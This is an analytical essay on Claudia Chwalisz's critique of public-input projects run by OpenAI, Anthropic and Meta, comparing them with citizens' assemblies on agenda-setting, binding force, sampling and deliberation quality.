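# Claudia Chwalisz's critique of AI companies' public-input projects

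## What Chwalisz argues and what a citizens' assembly is

Claudia Chwalisz designs and studies citizens' assemblies, and in 2022 she founded DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes them. In a citizens' assembly, organisers use a lottery to bring together a group that reflects a population. Its members learn about an issue, weigh the evidence together and make shared recommendations, usually to a government. In recent years OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have run looser exercises, asking members of the public how AI systems should behave. Chwalisz thinks these are useful experiments but not democratic oversight, because the companies choose the questions and can ignore the answers, and because the exercises fall short of the standards for a proper assembly.

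In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI invited proposals for ten $100,000 grants to test democratic processes for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans help draft a constitution, the written principles from which a model learns how to behave. Meta held Community Forums, which, according to Democracy Technologies, used Deliberative Polling, a method of surveying people before and after they discuss a subject.

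Chwalisz came to citizens' assemblies through her research on populism. Around 2012 she began to study how far people turn to populist parties because they have no say in the decisions that affect them, and in 2015 she published a book on the question, *The Populist Signal*. From 2018 to 2022 she led the work on citizen participation at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. Her official profile, DemocracyNext's *Claudia Chwalisz*, credits her there with the report *Catching the Deliberative Wave* (2020), a set of standards for running assemblies and a public database of more than 700 cases. Progressive Governance's *Claudia Chwalisz* (2022) names her among the small group of experts who designed permanent bodies in Paris and in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium. She therefore helped to write down the established standards to which she holds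 the companies. She is also an advocate, and her institute, DemocracyNext, exists to spread assemblies.

### How an assembly works

Chwalisz described the procedure in detail on the Denizen podcast in October 2024. A public authority that wants advice frames a question and sends out invitations, often about 30,000 letters to random addresses, in the name of a mayor, prime minister or president. Each letter states the issue, the meeting dates, the pay and what will happen to the recommendations.

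The people who say yes are not a fair sample, since some groups answer such letters more readily than others. Organisers therefore hold a second lottery among the volunteers, stratified so that the group drawn meets targets for gender, age, place of residence and social background. If a fifth of a city's residents are over 65, about a fifth of the seats go to people over 65. This corrects only for the traits that organisers measure, so people who like meetings may still be overrepresented. Pay and support with travel and childcare also help, because many people could not afford to come without them. A local assembly usually has between 35 and 65 members and a national one about 100, sometimes as many as 150.

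Whoever picks the evidence for a citizens' assembly can steer the result. To guard against this, a committee of about ten people with differing views on the issue usually chooses the reading material and speakers. The committee does not answer to the commissioning authority. Assembly members can also ask for more information, and the gaps of a few weeks between sessions give organisers time to find it.

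Members spend the first sessions getting to know each other and discussing which values the issue touches. In the learning phase, which takes longest, they hear from academics, civil society groups and people with direct experience of the problem, and on some subjects from philosophers or faith leaders. Then they deliberate, moving between small tables and the full room, and draft recommendations. Some assemblies hold a yes-or-no final vote, but a scale of one to five is common, with three meaning "I can live with this". A recommendation typically needs a score of three or higher from at least 75% of members. If a draft falls just short, the group amends it and votes again. The 75% can include members who find the recommendation acceptable but are not enthusiastic about it.

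Afterwards the authority should answer every recommendation, either with a yes and a timetable or with a no and its reasons.

Chwalisz uses the French Citizens' Convention on the end of life to show what an assembly can do with enough time. The government asked whether the existing law should change and, if so, how. By her figures, members met for 27 days over four months, heard more than 60 experts and wrote 67 recommendations in a 176-page report. She argues that in five days they could have produced only a list of broad priorities. She also recalls a member who opposed euthanasia on religious grounds throughout but voted for change. The member explained on French television that she did so because the others had listened to her without judging her and because she now understood their reasons.

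In one-off assemblies, Chwalisz says, a political authority almost always sets the topic, although members sometimes challenge the framing. The results are normally advisory. Largely for these reasons, she prefers permanent assemblies, which have a lasting legal basis and rotating members. Two of her complaints against the AI companies, about who sets the agenda and whether the results are binding, therefore also apply to many government assemblies. DemocracyNext counts more than 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide in *New Paper*, its introduction to a 2026 article that Chwalisz co-wrote. The institute cites growing evidence that these processes reduce polarisation and build trust, but acknowledges that they are slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale.

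### The Brussels address

Chwalisz applied these ideas to the AI companies in Brussels on 17 November 2025, at the annual conference of FARI, an AI institute that the city's two main universities run together. FARI's *Program & speakers* (2025) lists her on a one-hour panel about regulating AI and robotic agents, with four other people. Her comments on the companies come from about a hundred words of paraphrase in a DemocracyNext newsletter article, *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, so the wording may not be exactly hers. The organisers' report, *AI, Robots, & Us* (Hannaert and Jousset, 2025), covers her remarks more briefly and does not mention the companies. It records that she called for citizen involvement, new models of data governance and practical guidance for each sector rather than new overarching laws. FARI put recordings of the sessions on its YouTube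 channel.

She opened with the physicist Richard Feynman's 1955 remark about the atomic bomb, that scientific knowledge gives people the power to do good or bad but comes without instructions. She had drawn the same lesson from him on the podcast a year earlier. Science can be used to predict what will happen if a society does something, but whether to do it is a separate question. Whether to put facial recognition in schools or use predictive policing is a question of this kind. Engineers can estimate error rates, but they have no special authority on how much surveillance a child should live under.

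That is her main reason for calling AI a democratic question, and she gave two more. The first is that AI spreads quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and if public debate starts years after a technology has spread, the norms for its use are already set. The second is that a few private firms hold most of the expertise, so governments and the public lack the means to oversee them, while the firms help write their own rules.

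The argument from speed is awkward for someone who recommends assemblies, because a convention like the French one takes months, and AI companies can release several models in that time. DemocracyNext offers an answer in an earlier position statement on AI governance, which Chwalisz says she wrote. It suggests that deliberation may be an intentional way of slowing things down "just enough" to reach legitimate decisions that take account of safety. But someone would have to make the developers wait, and an assembly has no power of its own to do so.

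In the same statement, the institute makes its central claim about who should decide, which is that owners and workers of technology companies, experts or politicians cannot alone be responsible for answering political questions about AI. Experts still testify in an assembly, and politicians respond to it. The institute reasons that AI affects everyone, but nobody can take part in every decision. A lottery gives the job to different people each time, and they have time to study the issue.

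Parliaments also represent people who cannot take part themselves, but Chwalisz argued on the podcast that members of a citizens' assembly have better incentives than legislators. They cannot seek re-election, so they have no campaign to finance and less reason to think only as far as the next vote. Someone with more faith in elected legislatures could accept everything she says about the companies and still prefer ordinary regulation.

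### Three limits and a question

In Brussels, she credited the companies with broadening participation and setting precedents, then named three limits. First, the companies decide which questions to ask and how to frame them, and they often leave out key questions. For example, a company might ask how its chatbot should discuss public figures but not whether to release the chatbot. Second, the public's input does not bind the company's decisions. Third, the process has several faults, including digital-only formats, narrow samples, the exclusion of people without knowledge of AI, and unclear impact. DemocracyNext does not attribute any of these faults to a particular company.

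Some of the process faults are departures from assembly practice. One example is screening out people who know little about AI. Assemblies combine a lottery with a long learning phase so that people can start out ignorant and become informed, and screening defeats that purpose. The objection to digital formats depends more on Chwalisz's own judgement. She holds that trust grows when strangers do hard work together in the same room. She likes to tell the story of two members of an Irish assembly on same-sex marriage, a 50-year-old truck driver who had been openly homophobic all his life and a 26-year-old gay man from Dublin. They happened to sit at the same table and became close friends over five months. She doubts that this would have happened online, or in five days. She may be right, but one friendship is not enough evidence to judge how much an online process loses. She is open to using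 technology in assemblies. Her institute has worked with MIT researchers to record the small-group discussions of an assembly in Oregon, so that less of what people say there gets lost.

For DemocracyNext, the central question is whether a deliberative process can ever be "genuine democratic oversight" if the organisation that commissions it is the one it is meant to govern, or whether such processes are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking".

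This is more fundamental than the three limits, which a company could remove by letting participants choose the questions, promising to follow their answers and hiring an experienced assembly designer. Unless some outside authority held it to its promise, the company could still drop the arrangement a year later. Governments can abandon their assemblies too, but French voters can remove a government that ignores a convention, while participants in a company's project cannot remove its board. A company that holds an assembly on its own products also invites limits on its own business, whereas the French government had asked about the law on dying.

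"Legitimacy-seeking" is a milder charge than participation-washing, which means using public participation to make an organisation look democratic without giving participants power. OpenAI listed participation-washing among the dangers in its 2023 call, which also named DemocracyNext as one of its inspirations. The wording that DemocracyNext attributes to Chwalisz makes it easier to assume good faith, since a company can want public acceptance and also mean to share some control. She also posed the charge as a question, and answered that the experiments are important building blocks but not the final architecture of democratic governance. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the Meta and Anthropic projects as initial steps in a promising direction.

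When the podcast's host brought up OpenAI's board in 2024, Chwalisz replied that she would also love to try lotteries and deliberation inside many kinds of companies. DemocracyNext was already preparing pilots with Mondragon, a large federation of cooperatives in the Basque Country. Workers in a cooperative are its members and already have a formal say in how it is run, whereas chatbot users have no formal say in how the company behind the chatbot is run.

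In the address, Chwalisz also made two proposals that do not depend on the companies' consent. The first was AI localism, which means governing AI through cities, regions and other bodies close to where people use it. Verhulst and Chwalisz argue for it at length in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The second was a data commons. Companies have scraped Wikipedia, academic archives and government portals to train their models, and some institutions have reacted by putting their material behind paywalls. In the commons Chwalisz proposed, access would be governed rather than open by default, contributors would share in the benefits, technical tools would track where data came from, and the affected communities would take part in oversight.

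## Who sets the questions and who decides what follows

When an AI company consults the public about its products, it usually controls every step. It picks the question, runs the exercise or pays someone else to, interprets the answers and decides what to do about them. Chwalisz's objection about agenda-setting concerns the first step, and her objection about advisory status concerns the last. OpenAI's projects of 2023 and 2025 are good tests of both objections because the company publicly described each step.

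### The grants of 2023

In its call for proposals, OpenAI suggested eight questions, all about how AI systems should behave. They included when an assistant may give medical, financial or legal advice, when it should offer emotional support, and whether an image generator given the prompt "a CEO" should vary the people it depicts. Applicants could also write their own questions, but OpenAI restricted the grants to model behaviour because it can test a rule about behaviour by comparing two versions of a model. It acknowledged that a democratic process could also address issues such as the economic impact of AI and who gets the benefits.

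Democracy Technologies' opinion piece *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* complained that the list of questions left out the subjects OpenAI is most criticized for: transparency, copyright in training data and the use of resources. None of the eight questions deals with them. The freedom to write a new question was little help, since it had to be about how a model behaves, and not where its training data comes from.

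In *There's a model for democratizing AI*, an essay in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell goes further. He thinks OpenAI wanted the public to settle awkward political questions that it would rather not answer itself and that did not interfere with its profits. That is a little too strong, since strict limits on medical advice or emotional support could make a chatbot less attractive to customers. But OpenAI's list of questions included nothing on whether to release a model or how to share the money it earns.

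The opinion piece in Democracy Technologies also objects to a conflict of interest. It argues that a company should not commission and fund a democratic process for regulating its own industry, and that few people would trust an oil company to do so. The objection holds even if the company never interferes with the discussions, because it can still choose the questions. (The piece gives the grants as $10,000 each instead of $100,000, but the argument doesn't depend on the amount.) The writer would find such experiments more credible if companies used them for internal matters, such as whether OpenAI should outsource the labelling of toxic content to low-paid workers in Kenya. But internal matters are hard to separate from regulatory ones. A company's rules on when its chatbot may give medical advice concern its own product, yet a government might well want to regulate them too.

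OpenAI gave up more control over the choice of organisers than the conflict-of-interest argument suggests. According to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a joint committee of employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked the ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications. The teams designed their own procedures, and the grant terms required them to publish their reports and code, so the company could not easily have suppressed a result it disliked. But OpenAI still helped pick the teams and supported them throughout the programme.

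OpenAI wrote in the call that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions", and that the answers mattered less than better methods of reaching them. Chwalisz's objection that the results were only advisory therefore repeats what OpenAI had already said. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that the governance of the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". Whether the grants were a step towards such oversight depends on what followed them.

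In January 2024 OpenAI reported that one team, working with American participants, had produced guidelines that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, which is a reason to consult people repeatedly. OpenAI also announced a new "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to steer its models. It did not announce that it had adopted any team's rules. In 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who had advised the programme, wrote in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

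### The Model Spec survey

The next large exercise concerned the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI said that it wanted much broader public input in future and was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, and none had to read the Model Spec. Each participant saw between five and twenty invented requests to a chatbot, with four possible answers to each, and ranked the answers and explained the ranking.

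OpenAI chose the requests. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoVal*, a later OpenAI study of the same data, that the requests covered twelve parts of the Spec that could plausibly count as subjective, including the rules on erotica and political manipulation. The company therefore did not keep to safe subjects. Participants could also write their own criteria for a good answer. The agenda-setting objection still applies, because participants could judge only how a model responds to those requests.

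To turn thousands of rankings into possible rules, the company then gave a reasoning model the Spec and told it to rank the same answers. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of drafting changes to the Spec to resolve them. In one, a model proposed new wording and tested whether it increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them.

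OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, which it lists as a limitation of the study. Turning what people wrote into proposals the company considered adopting took a good deal of interpretation. Neither the agenda-setting objection nor the advisory one fully addresses this step. In a citizens' assembly, members draft the recommendations and vote on the wording, which leaves less for others to interpret.

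OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting the rest aside. One adopted change concerns political writing. The older text, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces, permitted "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. In a later version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) permits political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. The new wording is clearer, but it hardly changes what the model may do.

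OpenAI did not adopt two larger requests. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), there was substantial support for letting the model write political content tailored to particular people or groups, but the company refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI was sympathetic but postponed this until it had done more research and product work. The later version of the Spec still rules out both.

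OpenAI refused to do what participants wanted on political content, explaining that the study recorded individual preferences on particular requests and did not necessarily capture wider social effects such as mass political persuasion. That is a good reason to refuse, but OpenAI had designed the study this way. Members of a citizens' assembly would have heard about the danger before they voted, and they might well have agreed with the company.

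The same case also counts against simply demanding that companies must follow the results. If OpenAI had promised to follow this survey, it might have had to permit tailored political persuasion based on answers from people whom nobody had asked to consider the risks.

Almost three years after writing "at least for now", OpenAI still makes the final decision. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company says that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. It credits public feedback with many changes since the first version in 2024, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

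### How Anthropic wrote its constitution

Anthropic tried public input in 2023, but for the constitution it published in January 2026, it relied on its own staff and on reviewers it chose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people from the company as authors, together with "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and acknowledges feedback from colleagues and external reviewers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside names in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergymen: a pastor with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and a bishop with a background in moral theology.

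Askell and colleagues write that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Landemore objects that Anthropic wrote it with a small internal team, the model and a few outside experts, without involving the tens of millions of people who use Claude.

Chwalisz gave her Brussels address two months before Anthropic published the document, so she was not talking about it, but her objection about agenda-setting still applies. A company that decides which questions to ask the public can also decide to ask none. The reviewers may have improved the text considerably, but their only mandate came from Anthropic.

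### From advice to a binding decision

The word "advisory" covers a wide range of arrangements. Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, that measures how much authority a company or government has handed over to a democratic process. They took the idea partly from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes gradually from the driver to the machine.

Suppose that a company needs a rule on when its chatbot should refuse to answer questions about medicines. At each level the rule would come about differently:

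| Level | How the company would get its rule |
|---|---|
| L0 | Staff write the rule. |
| L1 | The company asks a public panel for advice, then writes the rule as it sees fit. |
| L2 | The panel writes the rule. It takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand, such as evidence that it would lead to overdoses. |
| L3 | The panel's rule takes effect and the company has no veto, unless the rule is illegal or technically impossible. |
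| L4 | The company commits itself in advance to holding a binding panel whenever a certain event occurs, for example before each new model comes out. |
| L5 | Democratic bodies that check one another decide when to hold panels on this subject and how to run them. |

At L3, Chwalisz's objection about advisory status would no longer apply, but her objection about agenda-setting would, because the company still picks the question. It could accept a binding answer on medicines and never ask whether to release the model. At L4 the company gives up control over when the panel meets, and at L5 over how the whole process works, but only within the area it has handed over. Ovadya and colleagues allow a company to be at different levels for different decisions, so one could reach L5 on medical advice and remain at L0 on releases.

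They place Anthropic's 2023 project and Meta's Community Forums at L1. To reach L2, Anthropic would have had to decide beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it would accept or reject them. By the same definitions, OpenAI's survey also belongs at L1. The 2026 constitution belongs at L0 because review by outsiders was not a democratic process.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company that moves to a higher level on the scale may bind itself to a bad decision if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative. They therefore also ask how good the process is, whether the organisation is legally and technically able to bind itself, and whether outside groups are strong enough to make it keep its commitments.

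A company can commit in advance to giving outsiders the final say on some decisions about its own product, as Meta has done with its Oversight Board. The board, which Meta did not design to represent the public, reviews decisions about what people may post. Its rulings on individual posts are binding, and Ovadya and colleagues put these at L4. Its broader opinions on policy are only advice, at L1, so Meta keeps control of the rules. A company's promise about an AI model could be equally narrow.

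### Participation-washing or sincere experiment

The worry about participation-washing is much older than OpenAI's 2023 use of the term. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein published a "ladder" of citizen participation, running from manipulation at the bottom, through token consultation, to citizen control at the top. Ovadya and colleagues name the ladder as an inspiration for their scale.

Critics of OpenAI's grants have made much the same charge. Programmable Mutter calls OpenAI's version of democracy a "thin patina of legitimacy". The opinion piece in Democracy Technologies suggests the grants may be a new form of lobbying. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, says the programme looks a lot like market research and points out that it had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releasing models.

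Outsiders can rarely check these claims about motive, but a company's actions are easier to observe. Later rounds are better evidence than a first experiment, because even a sincere first attempt will probably be small and advisory. If the company means to share power, it should start to say beforehand what it will do with the answers, ask questions whose answers could cost it money, and publish the answers it rejects, with its reasons. It should also give participants more authority over time. If it keeps repeating the first round and publicising it, the charge of participation-washing becomes hard to dismiss.

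OpenAI's record so far is mixed. It released the survey data, disclosed that it had rejected things many participants wanted, and listed doubts about the legitimacy of its own method. A company interested only in good publicity would probably not have drawn attention to any of this. But the change to the rule on political writing did not require OpenAI to give anything up, and its participants had no more authority in 2025 than in 2023. Most likely, the researchers are sincere and the company has not decided to give up any power. Chwalisz's first two objections don't depend on bad faith, because they concern who has control rather than why.

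### Regulation, influence and countervailing power

The companies can reply that they never offered these projects as a replacement for government. In the 2023 call OpenAI described its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for regulation. The strength of this reply depends on whether there is any regulation to complement. At about the same time, as Bensinger reported for Reuters, OpenAI had threatened to leave the European Union over its proposed AI rules, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the current draft "would be over-regulating". A company can consistently want regulation and dislike a particular draft, but the episode helps explain why Democracy Technologies wondered whether the grants were meant to distract from the need to regulate quickly.

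Ovadya and colleagues make a better case for involving companies. Developers know their own systems best, can act faster than a legislature, and have products that are used beyond the reach of any one national regulator. Some governments are also not very democratic. The authors, two of whom worked at Meta's AI laboratory, also appeal to companies' self-interest, arguing that in several critical areas democratic processes would cost a company much less than scrambling to comply with new regulation or being broken up under antitrust law. That argument may well persuade executives, but a sceptic will take it as a sign that the projects are there to keep regulators away.

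Advice can change decisions. OpenAI rewrote its rule on political content, and Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause from its 2023 project to train a released model. But a company free to choose among suggestions will tend to take the ones it already likes. Better evidence of influence would be a case where the public asked for something the company did not want and the company did it anyway, but neither example is clearly such a case.

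Farrell doubts that consultation is the right place to look for democratic control. In Programmable Mutter he argues that people need organisations with enough power to oppose the companies, and his example is the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. Film studios wanted permanent rights to AI likenesses of actors, including dead ones. Without waiting for the studios to consult them, the actors went on strike for several months, and the union won a deal that gave its members a chance to share in the profits from the technology.

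This is a problem for Chwalisz as well as for the companies. People chosen by lottery, however well they deliberate, lack a union's power to raise subjects its opponent would rather avoid and to make refusal expensive.

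## Who takes part and whether they deliberate

Chwalisz's third objection is that the AI companies also don't gather the public's advice carefully enough. She cites digital-only formats, narrow samples, the exclusion of people without knowledge of AI, and unclear impact. Democracy Technologies had earlier published almost the same list about two 2023 projects organised by the Collective Intelligence Project, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. The organisation called them alignment assemblies, its name for exercises that gather public views on AI. The list describes those two projects well, but it fits Meta's forums much less closely.

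### Voting on a chatbot's rules

For Collective Constitutional AI, the project with Anthropic, a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not let the researchers balance the sample by race. The sample was narrow because everyone in it lived in one country and had already taken some interest in AI, though it was about ten times the size of a national citizens' assembly.

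In a 2024 paper on the project, Anthropic and its partner write that they filtered out people with no familiarity with generative AI. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But according to the paper's appendix, participants had to have both discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. That would have excluded many people who had only heard of ChatGPT.

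Anthropic reports that the researchers used the filter because people in pilots without it were confused and submitted off-topic statements, and attempts to teach them about the subject did not solve the problem. Citizens' assemblies face the same difficulty and spend days teaching participants. The researchers recommend more teaching for communities that know little about AI, so they largely accept Chwalisz's later point.

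Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants normally had to vote on 30 before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. (The paper gives an average of 34, which is the number of votes per statement.) At half a minute per vote, the average participant spent less than 20 minutes voting. Participants did not discuss anything with each other. By comparison, members of the French convention on the end of life met for 27 days.

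The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275. It also removed proposals that a constitution could not put into effect, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers gave each statement a score:

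score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

This score, which the researchers call group-aware consensus, prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. If 95% of the large group and 40% of the small one agree with a statement, most participants support it, but it scores only 0.38. The lowest-scoring statement included in the constitution scored 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement if support is equal in both groups. The researchers based this threshold on the document's length rather than on democratic grounds. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95.

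The statement "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" failed. Democracy Technologies reports that 56% of participants supported it and 25% opposed it. The researchers had written it as one of their 21 examples. Members of a citizens' assembly could have discussed which communities it meant and what prioritizing them would involve, then amended it and voted again. A Polis participant could submit a better version, but those who had rejected the original might never see it.

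Agreement was generally high, and the researchers suggest that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. But the statements were easy to agree with. Few people will vote against "AI should be respectful", and nobody had to decide what the chatbot should do when respect conflicts with honesty. The researchers acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model.

They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so the one about respect became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

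Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. In this kind of training, a grader model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and the model being trained learns from those choices. The model trained on the public's constitution did about as well as the other on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the two were. The public's model showed less stereotyping in all nine categories tested, including disability and physical appearance, although Anthropic called the difference small. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, and the other model refused to answer.

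These results show that a company can train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. The researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model followed those principles. They also trained both models on the same prompts, and some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of them.

Participants had reason to expect that their votes would matter. The instructions said that the researchers would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and that participants would play a part in decision-making at a leading AI lab. But the chatbot was experimental, and the public could not use it. Anthropic reports in *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) that it added one principle from the project to the constitution of its released models. This principle tells Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible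 to them, and Anthropic credits it with reducing stereotyping. The project therefore had a fairly clear but small impact. Even the full set of principles would have had limited reach, because a constitution of this kind informs only parts of one stage of training, as *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* points out.

"Unclear impact" better describes the project with OpenAI. Over two weeks in June 2023, about 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked statements about what would make AI safe for the public. One of the most popular was that AI needs sufficient regulation, and worries about overregulation ranked last. Given an open question, people raised a subject well beyond how a chatbot should behave. In its published response, OpenAI promised research in line with the recommendations but did not name a specific step.

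The Collective Intelligence Project took no money from either company and kept editorial control, so the objection that a company should not pay for its own consultation does not apply. Divya Siddarth, one of its founders, told Democracy Technologies that the team could have spent ten years designing a perfect process but preferred to show with quick pilots that public input was possible. That is a good defence of a pilot, but OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec two years later again had people answer alone, although it covered more countries.

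### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's forums come much closer to a citizens' assembly. Meta runs them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, writes in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that the organisers recruit representative samples in several countries and give people briefing materials. The participants discuss the subject in small groups and put questions to experts and policymakers.

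A 2022 forum dealt with bullying in virtual reality. Two later forums, on AI chatbots and agents, brought together 1,500 people from six countries, including Brazil, Germany and India. That averages 250 people per country, more than in most national assemblies. Siu mentions no test of what participants already knew about AI, and the briefing materials should make one unnecessary. Chwalisz's criticisms that samples are narrow and that uninformed people are excluded therefore don't seem to apply to these forums.

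The forums are short and take place online. The first one on generative AI took place on 28 and 29 October 2023. Chwalisz expects a process that short to produce only broad priorities. The main result that Siu reports is similarly broad, namely that people are open to various uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed. Meta would still have to work out what a chatbot must tell its users, and when.

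The effect on Meta's products is also unclear. Siu does not name a product that the company changed because of a forum. Kris Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, does not name one either in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), though he calls the programme one of the most ambitious by any private company. Both argue for more public input, so an example would have helped their case. Rose hopes for new institutions, such as a "People's Constitutional AI Council", that could move from public input towards public oversight. He seems to agree with Chwalisz that the forums are not yet oversight.

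In September 2025, Siu wrote that Stanford would launch a forum with Cohere, DoorDash, Oracle, PayPal, Meta and Microsoft on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. By June 2026, Rose was describing a cross-industry effort to ask people around the world how companies should design AI. A company that shares a forum with others will find it harder to avoid a question that embarrasses it alone, but the companies may still all want to avoid the same questions, such as whether agents should be allowed to replace staff.

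Siu openly lists building "trust and legitimacy with users" among the new forum's aims, which is close to what Chwalisz calls legitimacy-seeking. Wanting trust is fine if the company earns it. Siu also thinks voluntary experiments are not enough and wants policymakers to give companies incentives to hold deliberations.

### What counts as deliberation

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) compares the purposes, designs and outcomes of projects by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and describes all of them as based on deliberative democracy. Chwalisz and Sammy McKinney, a researcher at her institute, define deliberation more strictly, as weighing evidence together with the goal of reaching a shared decision. People have to give reasons for their claims and listen to one another, and most of the exchange has to happen in real time.

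In *Five Dimensions of Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2025), McKinney and Chwalisz write that the Polis platform does not meet this definition when organisers use it on its own. They think voting on statements and adding new ones is closer to "opinion-mapping". Anthropic called its project "an online deliberation process", but by this definition no deliberation took place. The 2024 paper on the project suggests that letting participants deliberate, instead of only submitting statements and voting, could produce a more reflective public voice.

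Meta's forums are harder to classify. McKinney and Chwalisz count deliberative polls, the method Meta uses, as a proper form of deliberation, and they accept virtual meetings. A year later, *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, by Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), listed a shared decision among the requirements for deliberation. Read strictly, that definition would rule out deliberative polls, which end with each participant filling in a questionnaire alone.

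Suppose half the participants want a chatbot to remember what they tell it, and the other half worry about their privacy. A poll may measure opinion more accurately than an assembly, but it would report the split, perhaps a little narrower after the discussion, and leave the company to decide what to do. An assembly would have to look for a rule that most members could live with, such as a memory that stays off until the user turns it on.

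Polis can still be useful alongside an assembly. McKinney and Chwalisz note that organisers have used it to let the wider public help set an assembly's agenda or send in views on its topic. In Anthropic's project, participants could have met to discuss the statements that divided the two opinion groups, starting with the one about marginalized communities.

### Meeting in person or online

In Stefanotti's *#61 Deliberative Democracy and AI*, a later episode of the Denizen podcast, Chwalisz explains why she prefers long, in-person meetings. She thinks much of the trust between members grows over coffee or at a dinner before the first session. This informal time also helps them cope with a complex subject later. Organisers of online meetings often shorten it or leave it out.

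She also challenges the idea that online meetings are easier to join. In many virtual processes, she says, between a fifth and a third of the people selected had no home computer they could use for every session, either because they didn't own one or because they shared one with their family. Organisers who want a representative group have to solve that problem and teach people to use the software, so she thinks an online assembly, done properly, can cost more than one in person.

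In the 2026 paper, Chwalisz and her co-authors also prefer human contact because, they argue, assemblies train people in democratic skills such as listening, reasoning and handling conflict. They argue that technology can either strengthen these skills or replace them. The test is whether people still have the skill without the tool. People who have trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, but an AI system that writes a participant's arguments leaves that person no better at arguing.

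Chwalisz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI moderators. One example is Stanford's deliberation platform, which gives everyone in a small group the same speaking time and cuts them off when it runs out. Their argument is about automated moderation in general, not Meta's forums. A good human facilitator can let someone finish a painful story or notice that a quiet person wants to speak. But an equal time limit also protects quiet people from talkative ones. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few trained facilitators to meet demand. They also say that few of these tools have been empirically tested in the way they propose, so much of their case is reasoning about likely effects.

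The argument about skills gives a government a better reason to pay for long meetings than it gives a company. A government benefits if its citizens become better at handling disagreement, but a company that wants a rule for its chatbot may not care whether participants gain these skills.

The main reply to Chwalisz is that online formats reach more people in more countries. Bringing 1,500 people from six countries together for several weeks would be very expensive, and most of them could not leave their jobs for that long. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools for summarising written contributions can let tens of thousands of people take part in assemblies and consultations without losing minority views. It cites Engaged California, a state programme that first consulted residents on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Such tools address the concern about the number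 of participants, but people who contribute separately still do not have to listen to one another.

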